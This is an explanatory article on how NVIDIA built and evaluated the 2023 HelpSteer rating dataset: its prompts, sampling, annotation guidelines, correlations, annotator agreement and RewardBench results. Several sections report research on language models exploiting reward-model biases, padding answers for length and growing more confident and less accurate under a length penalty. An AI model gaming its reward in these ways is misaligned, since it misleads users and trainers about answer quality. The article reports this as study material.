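# How NVIDIA built the original HelpSteer dataset (2023)

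## Why NVIDIA wanted ratings of separate qualities

HelpSteer is a dataset for training language models to give more helpful answers. It contains 37,120 pairs of a prompt (what a user asks a model) and a response (the model's answer), each with human ratings of the response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA, the chip company, released it in November 2023. The accompanying paper, *HelpSteer* (2023) by Wang, Dong and colleagues, has eleven authors, all at NVIDIA. They bought the ratings from Scale AI, which supplies human annotators. A conference version (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) followed in June 2024 at NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, in Mexico City.

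Open datasets of human judgements already existed in 2023, and some were much larger than HelpSteer. But according to Wang and colleagues, they didn't record why people had found one response more helpful than another.

### How human judgements train a model

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A user would want one sentence, but the model completes it with George W. Bush's name and then adds text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

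*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that most later work followed. To build InstructGPT, the OpenAI team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a model to reproduce good responses that people had written to sample prompts. Next they collected preference data by having annotators rank several model-written responses to the same prompt. They used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for the kind of response that annotators liked. The last step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3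 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In that last step, the reward model's scores replace human ratings, so the language model learns any errors the reward model makes in predicting the annotators' preferences.

The usual way to get scores out of comparisons is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give in this form. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

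$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so $R$ can use any feature of the text that helps predict which response people preferred.

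RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer stage that trains models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human preferences remain the main training data for style and other qualities that no program can check.

### How "better" can come to mean "longer"

Here is an invented example. An annotator compares two responses to each of three prompts.

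| Prompt | Shorter response | Longer response | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Longer | It is right |
| How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | Ten minutes. | Ten minutes, then put it in cold water so that it peels easily. | Longer | The tip is useful |
| Sum up this email in one sentence. | One accurate sentence | A rambling paragraph | Shorter | The user asked for one sentence |

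Ordinary preference data records which response the annotator chose but not why. A reward model that scores responses only by length would match the annotator's choice two times out of three. Length is also easier to learn than the geography needed to judge the Australian question, so training can easily produce a reward model that relies on length. RLHF then trains the language model to pad its responses, and eventually a wrong answer in four paragraphs outscores a right one in a single line. If the annotator had instead rated every response for correctness and verbosity, "Sydney" would have scored zero for correctness and the rambling paragraph would have scored high for verbosity, so the data would distinguish the two cases.

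Singhal and colleagues found much the same thing in three real datasets. WebGPT, from OpenAI, has long answers to general questions with human labels. The second dataset has technical answers from Stack Exchange with upvotes as labels, and the third, RLCD, has conversations with machine-made labels. The labels had a modest bias towards length. Always choosing the longer response identified the preferred one 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD.

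The effect after training was large. On WebGPT, RLHF lengthened the average response from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. Among responses of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained. On RLCD 27% remained, and on Stack Exchange 53% did.

They then threw away the reward model and put in its place a formula that looked at nothing except length. Against the SFT model it started from, the length-only model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, where ordinary RLHF had won 58%. On RLCD it won 64% against 63%. (The judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and such judges may have a taste for length themselves. That can't be the whole story, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses won only 48% on WebGPT, although those responses were longer still.)

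Attempts to fix this by balancing the data, so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones, had mixed results. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange. On WebGPT it removed the link between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the link barely weakened. Singhal and colleagues attributed the problem to a small set of easy examples, most of which favor the longer response, while the reward models learned little from the rest. Wang and colleagues were referring to this work when they warned of models that prioritize length over substance.

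Length still biases reward models in 2026, though not always toward longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was sometimes concise and sometimes padded to well over twice the length. Length affected the choices of all five. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against wordiness, had the opposite bias and would choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

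### The open datasets of 2023

Wang and colleagues compare HelpSteer with two open datasets that, like theirs, cover general use rather than a single task.

| Dataset | Conversations | Qualities with ratings | Mean prompt length (characters) | Mean response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 37,100 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 2,492 | 497 |
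| Open Assistant | 59,400 | Quality, creativity, humor | 398 | 396 |
| HH-RLHF | 337,700 | None (comparisons only) | 794 | 311 |

Anthropic built HH-RLHF by paying workers to chat with its models, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. Separately, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The paper reports about 162,000 comparisons in all, so the figure of 337,700 in NVIDIA's table probably includes both responses from each pair.

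Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" undefined. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, and they thought human feedback was most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. On that view, asking annotators to break their judgement into parts would lose the advantage of using people. Leaving the term undefined also made the data noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

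Wang and colleagues objected to relying on unexplained preferences, which they called "intellectually unsatisfying" and wasteful of data and computing power. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which they used as a reference point, had needed 1.4 million private comparisons. That figure shows how much data the black-box approach could require, but only experiments can show whether a dataset of ratings would do the same job with less.

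Open Assistant was closer to what NVIDIA wanted. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. People submitted 152,867 of them, and the rest are synthetic. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, ranked competing replies and rated messages on five-point scales. The scales included the three qualities in NVIDIA's table, along with helpfulness, violence and rudeness.

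Ratings of separate qualities already existed, but Wang and colleagues objected to the choice of qualities. Creativity and humor are welcome in a story, but they add nothing when the task is to sort customer complaints into categories, and they can do harm in a formal business setting.

The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their ratings. The average Open Assistant prompt is a few sentences long. The average HelpSteer prompt is more than six times as long, mainly because so many include a text to work on, such as an article to summarize or a passage with a question about it.

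### What went wrong with Open Assistant

NVIDIA wanted the data for SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF that an NVIDIA team including some of the HelpSteer researchers had published a month earlier (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023). SteerLM fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with scores, so that a user can later request, for example, high quality and low humor. The dataset must therefore score each response separately on every quality the user may want to adjust, and it must include poor responses as well as good ones. Comparisons alone are not enough, because they rank one response above another without placing either on a scale.

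Besides the problem of response length, Dong and colleagues objected that RLHF reduces everything people value to one number and fixes the balance among those values during training, even though different users want different things. NVIDIA advertised SteerLM to developers using the example of video games, where a character's way of talking should change with the scene.

They also had evidence that the ratings helped. Their 43-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Open Assistant without ratings, reached 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers. With the volunteers' ratings added, it reached 96.2%, and they credited most of the gain to the rating for quality. They acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so the exact size of the gain is somewhat uncertain.

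But the results also had faults, which led directly to HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues report that the responses were largely helpful, but that some contained factual errors and others were incoherent, oversimplified or far too wordy. The model was also weak at rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction (pulling particular items out of a text) and closed question answering (answering from a text that the user supplies). They give no counts for these faults, so their account is best read as drawn from experience with the model.

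Their explanation for the weak tasks is plausible. All five usually require a reference text in the prompt, and volunteers who contribute for fun may not want to paste in a long document and read it closely enough to judge the answer. Paying customers have such documents, and the same five tasks made up about 19% of the sample of prompts to OpenAI's service that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type.

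### The case for the four qualities

To address this complaint, annotators would rate each response's correctness (for factual errors), coherence (for incoherence), complexity (for oversimplification) and verbosity (for wordiness), along with its overall helpfulness. Other groups at the time were having GPT-4 produce such ratings, but Wang and colleagues distrusted scores that no human had checked, and OpenAI's terms of use gave them a further reason to pay people.

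NVIDIA's researchers also justify each quality separately, drawing partly on research into single tasks. Earlier work on summarization had identified accuracy, coverage and coherence as parts of a good summary, and work on long answers had identified relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers define a correct response as one that includes all the pertinent facts and no errors, and a coherent response as one that is consistent and clear. They consider both qualities necessary for users to trust a model on any task.

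NVIDIA's argument for rating the other two qualities, complexity and verbosity, is weaker. Complexity is the intellectual depth of a response, from something anyone could write to something that takes an expert. NVIDIA included it because people tend to trust experts more. An annotator might therefore prefer a complex answer even when it doesn't help the user. A child asking about gravity, for example, is better off with a simple one. Verbosity is the amount of detail in a response. NVIDIA included it because earlier studies had found that people prefer longer responses, possibly because they are more likely to contain something relevant.

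More complexity or verbosity doesn't always make a response better. These qualities make more sense as adjustable settings, which is how SteerLM treats them, so a user can ask for an answer that is both correct and short. Verbosity had also misled reward models, and rating it separately lets training account for it.

Wang and colleagues admit that the list is "not exhaustive" and call it a foundation for curating data. Later work suggests why gaps in such a list could matter. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted reward for every extra token. Responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. They think this happened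 because features like length and confidence go together in the data, and a model that can no longer earn reward through one shifts to another.

That experiment used RLHF, not SteerLM, and a penalty rather than ratings. Still, a correctness rating could catch the lost accuracy, while none of NVIDIA's four qualities covers how confident a response sounds. An annotator could mark a response down for that only in the overall helpfulness rating.

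## Collecting the prompts, responses and ratings

### The prompts

Wang and colleagues used 10,459 prompts. All are single-turn, meaning that the user makes one request with no earlier conversation, so the dataset has no ratings of how a model handles follow-up questions. Scale AI wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates, which are standard wordings with a gap for new material (for example, "Summarize this text in two sentences", followed by a different article each time). NVIDIA used both sources for variety. The team threw out about 20% of the prompts as unsatisfactory, so the original pool must have held about 13,000.

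Both sources are artificial, since the prompts reflect what a contractor or a template designer expected users to ask. OpenAI, by contrast, trained InstructGPT mostly on prompts from its own customers, as Ouyang and colleagues describe. NVIDIA did use OpenAI's list of task types, taking open question answering (with no text supplied), generation and brainstorming, and adding the five tasks on which the Open Assistant model had been weak.

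The paper's account of the mix is confusing. Each category got "roughly 10%", except the five weak tasks, which got "the remaining 20%". Three tasks at 10% each and five sharing 20% would total only 50%. The shares add up to 100% if all eight tasks got 10% and the five weak tasks shared an extra 20%. Those five would then make up 70% of the prompts, or 14% each if they split the extra equally.

| Task | OpenAI's customers | HelpSteer, on this reading |
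|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 10% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 10% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 10% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 14% |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 14% |
| Classification | 3.5% | 14% |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 14% |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 14% |
| Chat and other | 11.9% | None |

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on NVIDIA's successor dataset, describes the original prompts as "exclusively" business tasks with context documents. That can't be quite right, because brainstorming rarely needs a document, and a sample prompt in *Announcing HelpSteer*, NVIDIA's blog post for the release, just asks about the spiciest chili in the world. "Mostly" would fit both the 70% figure and the average prompt length.

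### The responses

An in-house NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters, which the HelpSteer2 paper calls Nemotron-2, wrote four responses to each prompt. The responses had to differ to be useful, so NVIDIA had the model pick tokens at random, within limits. Always choosing the most likely next token would have produced the same response four times.

At every step a language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

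$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. NVIDIA used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Top-p, set to 0.80, had the largest effect on sampling. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 80% and discards the rest. Suppose five candidates have probabilities of 40%, 24%, 16%, 12% and 8%. The first three add up to 80%, so the last two are discarded, and the model picks among the remaining three with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. This removes unlikely tokens that could spoil a sentence but still lets the four responses differ. The other two settings probably mattered little. A top-k of 1,000 limits the choice to the 1,000 most likely tokens, but top-p usually leaves fewer than that, and a repetition penalty of 1.0 has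 no effect.

All four responses still came from one model, with one set of habits, and for HelpSteer2 NVIDIA drew on several.

Four responses to each of 10,459 prompts would make 41,836, but the finished dataset has 37,120, which is 4,716 (about 11%) fewer. Wang and colleagues say that they and Scale AI filtered out substandard annotations at various stages, but they don't break the losses down by stage or reason. If the filters mainly removed responses that were hard to rate, the remaining ratings will make the task look easier than it was.

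### What the annotators rated

Annotators gave each response five whole-number scores. The guidelines describe every level, here in condensed form:

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Misses the point entirely | All wrong, irrelevant or the wrong task | Incomprehensible | A child could follow it | Nothing beyond the request |
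| 1 | Mostly off target but slightly useful | Some correct parts, mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow | Needs some schooling | Short, could still lose words |
| 2 | Partly useful, misses the overall goal | A mix of right and wrong | Some contradictions or confusing parts | Needs a high school education | Average for the request |
| 3 | Mostly what the user wanted | Small omissions, nothing misleading | One or two unclear places | A university student of the subject could have written it | Long, with room for more |
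| 4 | Exactly what the user wanted | Complete and free of errors | Clear and consistent throughout | An expert could have written it | Very long, wordy or detailed |

A response that leaves out a small detail can still get a 3 for correctness, but one that contains a misleading statement or an invented fact should get no more than a 2. Correctness also covers completeness and whether the response did the task at all, so a low score can mean that a response was false or merely unfinished. In NVIDIA's chili example, both sample responses name the same chili, but the shorter one scores 1 for correctness and the fuller one scores 4.

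Verbosity depends on the prompt as well as the length of the reply. "Yes" is a succinct reply to a yes-or-no question. A reply that also restates the question and explains the reasons is verbose, though the same number of words might be terse for a harder question.

In the paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues define complexity as intellectual depth, but the annotation guidelines define it mostly by vocabulary and sentence structure. The top two levels also mention who could have written the response. NVIDIA's blog post mentions only vocabulary and sentence structure, and the HelpSteer2 guidelines call the attribute "Simple vs. Complex Language". Depth and difficult language often go together, but a good teacher can explain a deep idea in plain words. Because the annotators worked from the guidelines, it is safer to read the scores as a measure of language.

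### The blue-light example

The guidelines came with five sample prompts, each with two or three scored responses. The paper shows one of these prompts, which asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light. According to the passage, blue light has a short wavelength, and doctors link such light to a greater risk of eye damage. It also says that computer screens and televisions give off more blue light than other electronics because they commonly use liquid crystal displays.

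| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the opening sentence of the passage | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Gives the eye risk, then the screens and their displays | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Gives the short wavelength and its sources, then the eye risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Response 1 shows why separate scores are useful. Its one sentence is clear, so it gets full marks for coherence. It is also consistent with the passage, but it isn't a summary and leaves out everything important, so it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

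The other two responses differ only in their complexity scores. Response 2 gets a 3, which under the guidelines means an average adult outside the field couldn't have written it. That is hard to believe, because the response is two sentences taken almost word for word from a popular article. The score makes more sense as a reaction to the phrase "liquid crystal displays".

Response 3 has a small flaw that its scores don't reflect. It links eye damage especially to "prolonged exposure" to screens, but the passage doesn't mention prolonged exposure. Under a strict reading of the guidelines, this is added information, which rules out a 4 for correctness. So the example ratings used to teach annotators the scale were more lenient than the written rules.

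### Rating one response at a time

Annotators scored each response by itself, as SteerLM requires, and didn't have to pick the best of the four. Wang and colleagues add that this saves work. A prompt with $n$ responses has only $n$ items to rate but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of $n$.

For NVIDIA's four responses that means 4 ratings against 6 comparisons, a modest saving, and each rating consists of five scores. With two responses, comparing is less work (one comparison against two ratings). The gap becomes large only with many responses, and then there is a shortcut. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. One ranking of nine responses yields all 36 pairs, and the annotator reads each response only once. So the claim holds if every pair is a separate job, but InstructGPT's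 annotators hadn't worked that way. (The 36 pairs do overlap heavily in what they teach. OpenAI's reward model overfitted when it treated them as separate examples, until the team grouped all the pairs from a prompt together.)

There is a better argument for ratings in the HelpSteer2 paper, where Wang and colleagues point out a weakness of the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. If $f(x)$ is any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, then

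$$\big(R(x,y_1)+f(x)\big)-\big(R(x,y_2)+f(x)\big)=R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)$$

and the predictions stay the same. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore give 4 to a response to one prompt and 2 to a response to another, although the first is no better. Ratings on a fixed scale are comparable across prompts, provided that annotators apply the scale consistently.

A drawback of ratings is that they miss small differences. With five levels, two responses will often get the same score even when a reader would prefer one. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured this by collecting both ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses, which a small model had written. Human ratings on a seven-point scale tied in 40.8% of 500 pairs. In about two thirds of those ties, people who compared the two responses directly picked a winner.

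Ratings and comparisons gave different results for about 60% of all pairs. In most of those pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods favored opposite responses in only about 14% of all pairs.

NVIDIA later saw the same effect in its own data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The other four attributes can break some ties, as complexity does for the second and third blue-light summaries, but a difference in complexity doesn't show which response a user would prefer.

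It is unclear whether training on ratings or comparisons produces the better model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Each reward model looked better when people judged the results with the same kind of feedback it was trained on. When people compared responses, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against an OpenAI model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one.

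HelpSteer's ratings may also have been less independent than the description suggests. Under the guidelines, annotators received each prompt with "a variable number of outputs", so they could have seen several responses to it together. An annotator who has just read an excellent summary may well rate the next one more harshly.

### The annotators and the checks

About 200 Scale AI contractors in the United States rated the responses. Scale had also supplied some of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Candidates first did trial assignments, which included an English test. Those who passed took a course on the task that ended with a test of 35 sample responses. Wang and colleagues don't give the pass mark or the number who failed. The final dataset averages roughly 186 responses per annotator.

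Scale AI then ran automated checks and had people review every annotation at least twice. NVIDIA did its own quality check afterward and removed more annotations.

The HelpSteer2 paper states that only one annotator scored each response in HelpSteer. This is consistent with the two reviews per annotation if the reviewers checked existing scores instead of producing their own. A reviewer who sees a 3 for helpfulness has to decide whether 3 is defensible, and for many responses a 2 or a 4 would be equally defensible. This kind of review catches carelessness and misread instructions, but it doesn't show what a second person would have chosen without seeing the first score. HelpSteer therefore has no measure of agreement between annotators, which NVIDIA added in HelpSteer2 by having at least three annotators score each response.

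The prompts and responses are all in English, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the data would improve a model in other languages. They also acknowledge that the ratings probably reflect American ideas of a helpful answer, since every annotator lived in the United States. They suggest that others repeat the procedure in other languages and countries.

According to the HelpSteer paper, Scale AI follows several outside standards, including the Anker Methodology, to provide "fair and competitive pay". The rate depends on the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living, and workers can see it on Scale's platform. Scale also has a support team for pay disputes and a hotline for anonymous complaints. The paper doesn't give the rate, the time a rating took or the total bill, so readers can't check whether the pay was fair, and a team planning a similar dataset can't use the paper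 to draw up a budget.

### The license, and why GPT-4 had no part

NVIDIA released HelpSteer under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, change and use the data, including commercially, as long as they credit the source. That choice ruled out having GPT-4 write or rate the responses, which would have been cheaper.

OpenAI's terms at the time barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A company that trained its own chatbot on GPT-4's ratings might violate those terms, whatever license the dataset carried. Wang and colleagues thought such training could lead to lawsuits, and they questioned whether anyone could truly open-source such data. HelpSteer avoided this problem because its responses came from NVIDIA's own model and its ratings from paid contractors.

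They also objected to unchecked ratings from a machine whose biases were poorly understood. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some idea of the price and quality of such ratings, although it used the older and weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers paid $150 for 24,600 machine ratings, or about 0.6 cents each. When comparing responses, GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, while a fourth person agreed 62.7% of the time. When rating responses on a seven-point scale, it differed from the three people's average by 0.9 points, compared with 1.08 for the fourth person.

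That last result is less impressive than it looks because GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6 and almost never a 7, while people often gave a 7. Scores near the middle of the usual range are rarely far from an average, but they do less to separate good responses from mediocre ones. GPT-3.5's ratings tied in 57.4% of pairs, compared with 40.8% for people's ratings.

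## What the ratings measure and how reliable they are

### Averages and correlations

Annotators gave most responses high marks for coherence and low ones for complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues report these figures:

| Attribute | Mean (0 to 4) | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
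| Verbosity | 1.53 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The last column gives Pearson correlations. To compute one, take a response's distance from the average on each of two attributes, measured in standard deviations, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all $n$ responses:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}$$

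A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. In HelpSteer, each extra point for correctness goes with about 0.84 extra points for helpfulness, compared with 0.27 for each extra point for verbosity.

Wang and colleagues compare these correlations with Open Assistant's, where the quality rating is the closest equivalent to helpfulness. Humor correlates with quality at −0.10 and creativity at 0.34, which they take as support for their own choice of attributes. The comparison supports choosing correctness and coherence, but creativity correlates more strongly with quality than either complexity or verbosity does with helpfulness.

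### Correctness and helpfulness overlap

The team also fitted a regression that predicts helpfulness from a weighted sum of the other four scores. It explains 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and all four scores are statistically significant predictors.

Correctness alone explains about 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and the other three attributes together add about 0.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the table allows it, because with a single predictor the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.8525 squared is 0.727. Guessing the average helpfulness for every response gives a typical error of 0.98 points. Knowing the correctness score cuts the error to 0.51, and knowing all four scores leaves it at 0.51. Statistical significance means little here, because with 37,120 responses even a tiny effect passes the test.

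Coherence alone would explain about 40%, but it adds almost nothing beyond correctness because the two ratings carry much the same information. The published figures are consistent only if coherence and correctness correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

Some of the overlap between correctness and helpfulness comes from the guidelines' broad definition of correctness, and NVIDIA's chili example shows how large the effect can be. The prompt asks which chili is the spiciest in the world, and whether it is a type of chili or made from another ingredient. The first response says only, in two clumsy sentences, that it is the Carolina Reaper and that this is a type of chili. It scores 1 for both correctness and helpfulness. The second gives the same answer but adds who bred the pepper, from which parents, and how hot it is. It scores 4 for both.

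Nothing in the first response conflicts with the second, and the prompt didn't ask about breeding or heat. A score of 1 is supposed to mean "mostly wrong or incomplete", which seems harsh. The other three scores are also lower for the first response, so the annotator may have let one general impression lower every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Either way, anyone who uses the correctness scores to measure factual accuracy will misread some of them.

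### What the correlations say about causes

Annotators who gave a response a high score for correctness usually gave it a high score for helpfulness too. Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness and coherence have "a significant influence on perceived helpfulness", but correlation doesn't establish influence. The scores could rise together because accurate answers help people, because the two definitions overlap, or because of a halo effect, and the ratings aren't enough to separate these explanations. A direct test would be to insert an error into a good response, change nothing else, and have new annotators rate both versions.

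The correlations also depend on which responses people rated. Wang and colleagues found quite different values in HelpSteer2, which used nearly the same guidelines but stronger models. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, probably because almost every response was now coherent (the mean was 3.64) and the coherence scores varied little. Correctness's correlation with helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Since HelpSteer2 averages several annotators' ratings, one person's mood can't explain such a high correlation.

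The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues interpret this as annotators being less swayed by long answers, which would be good for reward models. But the average response also tripled in length, from 497 characters to 1,493, which could explain some of the drop. Extra text often supplies something the user needed when most answers are short, but it is more likely to be padding when they are already long.

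When most answers are short, a longer one often includes something the user needed, but when most answers are three times as long, extra text is more likely to be padding.

### How much of a score depends on the prompt

A reward model usually has to choose between responses to the same prompt, so it matters whether the ratings differ within a prompt or mainly from one prompt to the next. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward models compare responses across prompts, gives the share of variation that lies between prompts:

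| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 24% | 2% |
| Correctness | 29% | 7% |
| Coherence | 30% | 8% |
| Complexity | 68% | 64% |
| Verbosity | 46% | 0% |

In both datasets, the prompt accounts for about two thirds of the variation in complexity scores. Any model will answer a question about contract law in technical language, so the score depends more on the topic than on how the model writes.

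Scores for the other attributes depend on the prompt far more in HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2. One likely reason is that a single model wrote all four HelpSteer responses to each prompt, so a prompt it couldn't handle produced four bad ones. The mix of tasks probably affects verbosity scores, since a classification prompt tends to get four very short answers. If the same annotator scored all four responses, that person's leniency would also show up as a difference between prompts.

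### Agreement between annotators

HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, so its ratings include no measure of agreement. (The paper does contain one agreement figure, a kappa of 0.383, but it describes volunteers who ranked finished models.) The best available evidence is indirect and comes from HelpSteer2, where Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

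$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which one annotator gave score $i$ and the other gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share you would expect if each annotator used each score just as often but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference between scores, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

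Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree. If two annotators each give half the responses a 3 and half a 4, they would disagree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. If each instead gives 90% of the responses a 4 and the rest a 3, chance disagreement falls to 18%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11. This probably explains some of the low kappa values for coherence, where most responses score near the top.

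| Attribute | Early annotations | After changes to the process | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The rating process changed in several ways during the project. If the usual three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more were added. Annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them use the scale consistently. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the instructions are unclear, and Scale removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. At the end, NVIDIA dropped samples on which the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, about half of all annotations were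 removed.

Some of the improvement comes from the filtering itself. If the first three annotators give a response 1, 3 and 4, and the two extra ones both give 3, NVIDIA keeps the three 3s because they agree best, and the response looks unanimous. This effect can be large. For comparisons that NVIDIA collected on the same responses, Wang and colleagues report that keeping the three closest judgements and removing samples with wide disagreement raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, without any new judgements.

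The final HelpSteer2 agreement figures don't apply to HelpSteer, which had no ratings from a second or third annotator to filter with. The early HelpSteer2 figures are a closer comparison because they describe individual annotators from the same company working from similar guidelines. But HelpSteer's annotators saw different prompts and weaker responses, and reviewers had checked their scores at least twice, so HelpSteer's agreement could have been higher or lower than 0.465.

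Even in HelpSteer2, a single annotator's score has limited reliability. *Poolwise* compares one annotator with the others and puts reliability at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. It is therefore safer for HelpSteer users to rely on averages over many responses and to treat any one coherence or complexity score as a rough opinion.

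### The RewardBench comparison of 2024

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues tested the data more directly by training Meta's Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each of four datasets. They scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 items. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better one higher, so guessing gives 50%.

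The Chat category pairs good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard pairs great ones with good ones. Safety tests whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous. Reasoning pairs right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
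| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

HelpSteer scored lowest overall, 13 points behind Open Assistant, the volunteer-built dataset it was meant to improve on. The whole gap comes from Safety and Reasoning, where HelpSteer trails by 19 and 35 points. It is slightly ahead on Chat and Chat-Hard.

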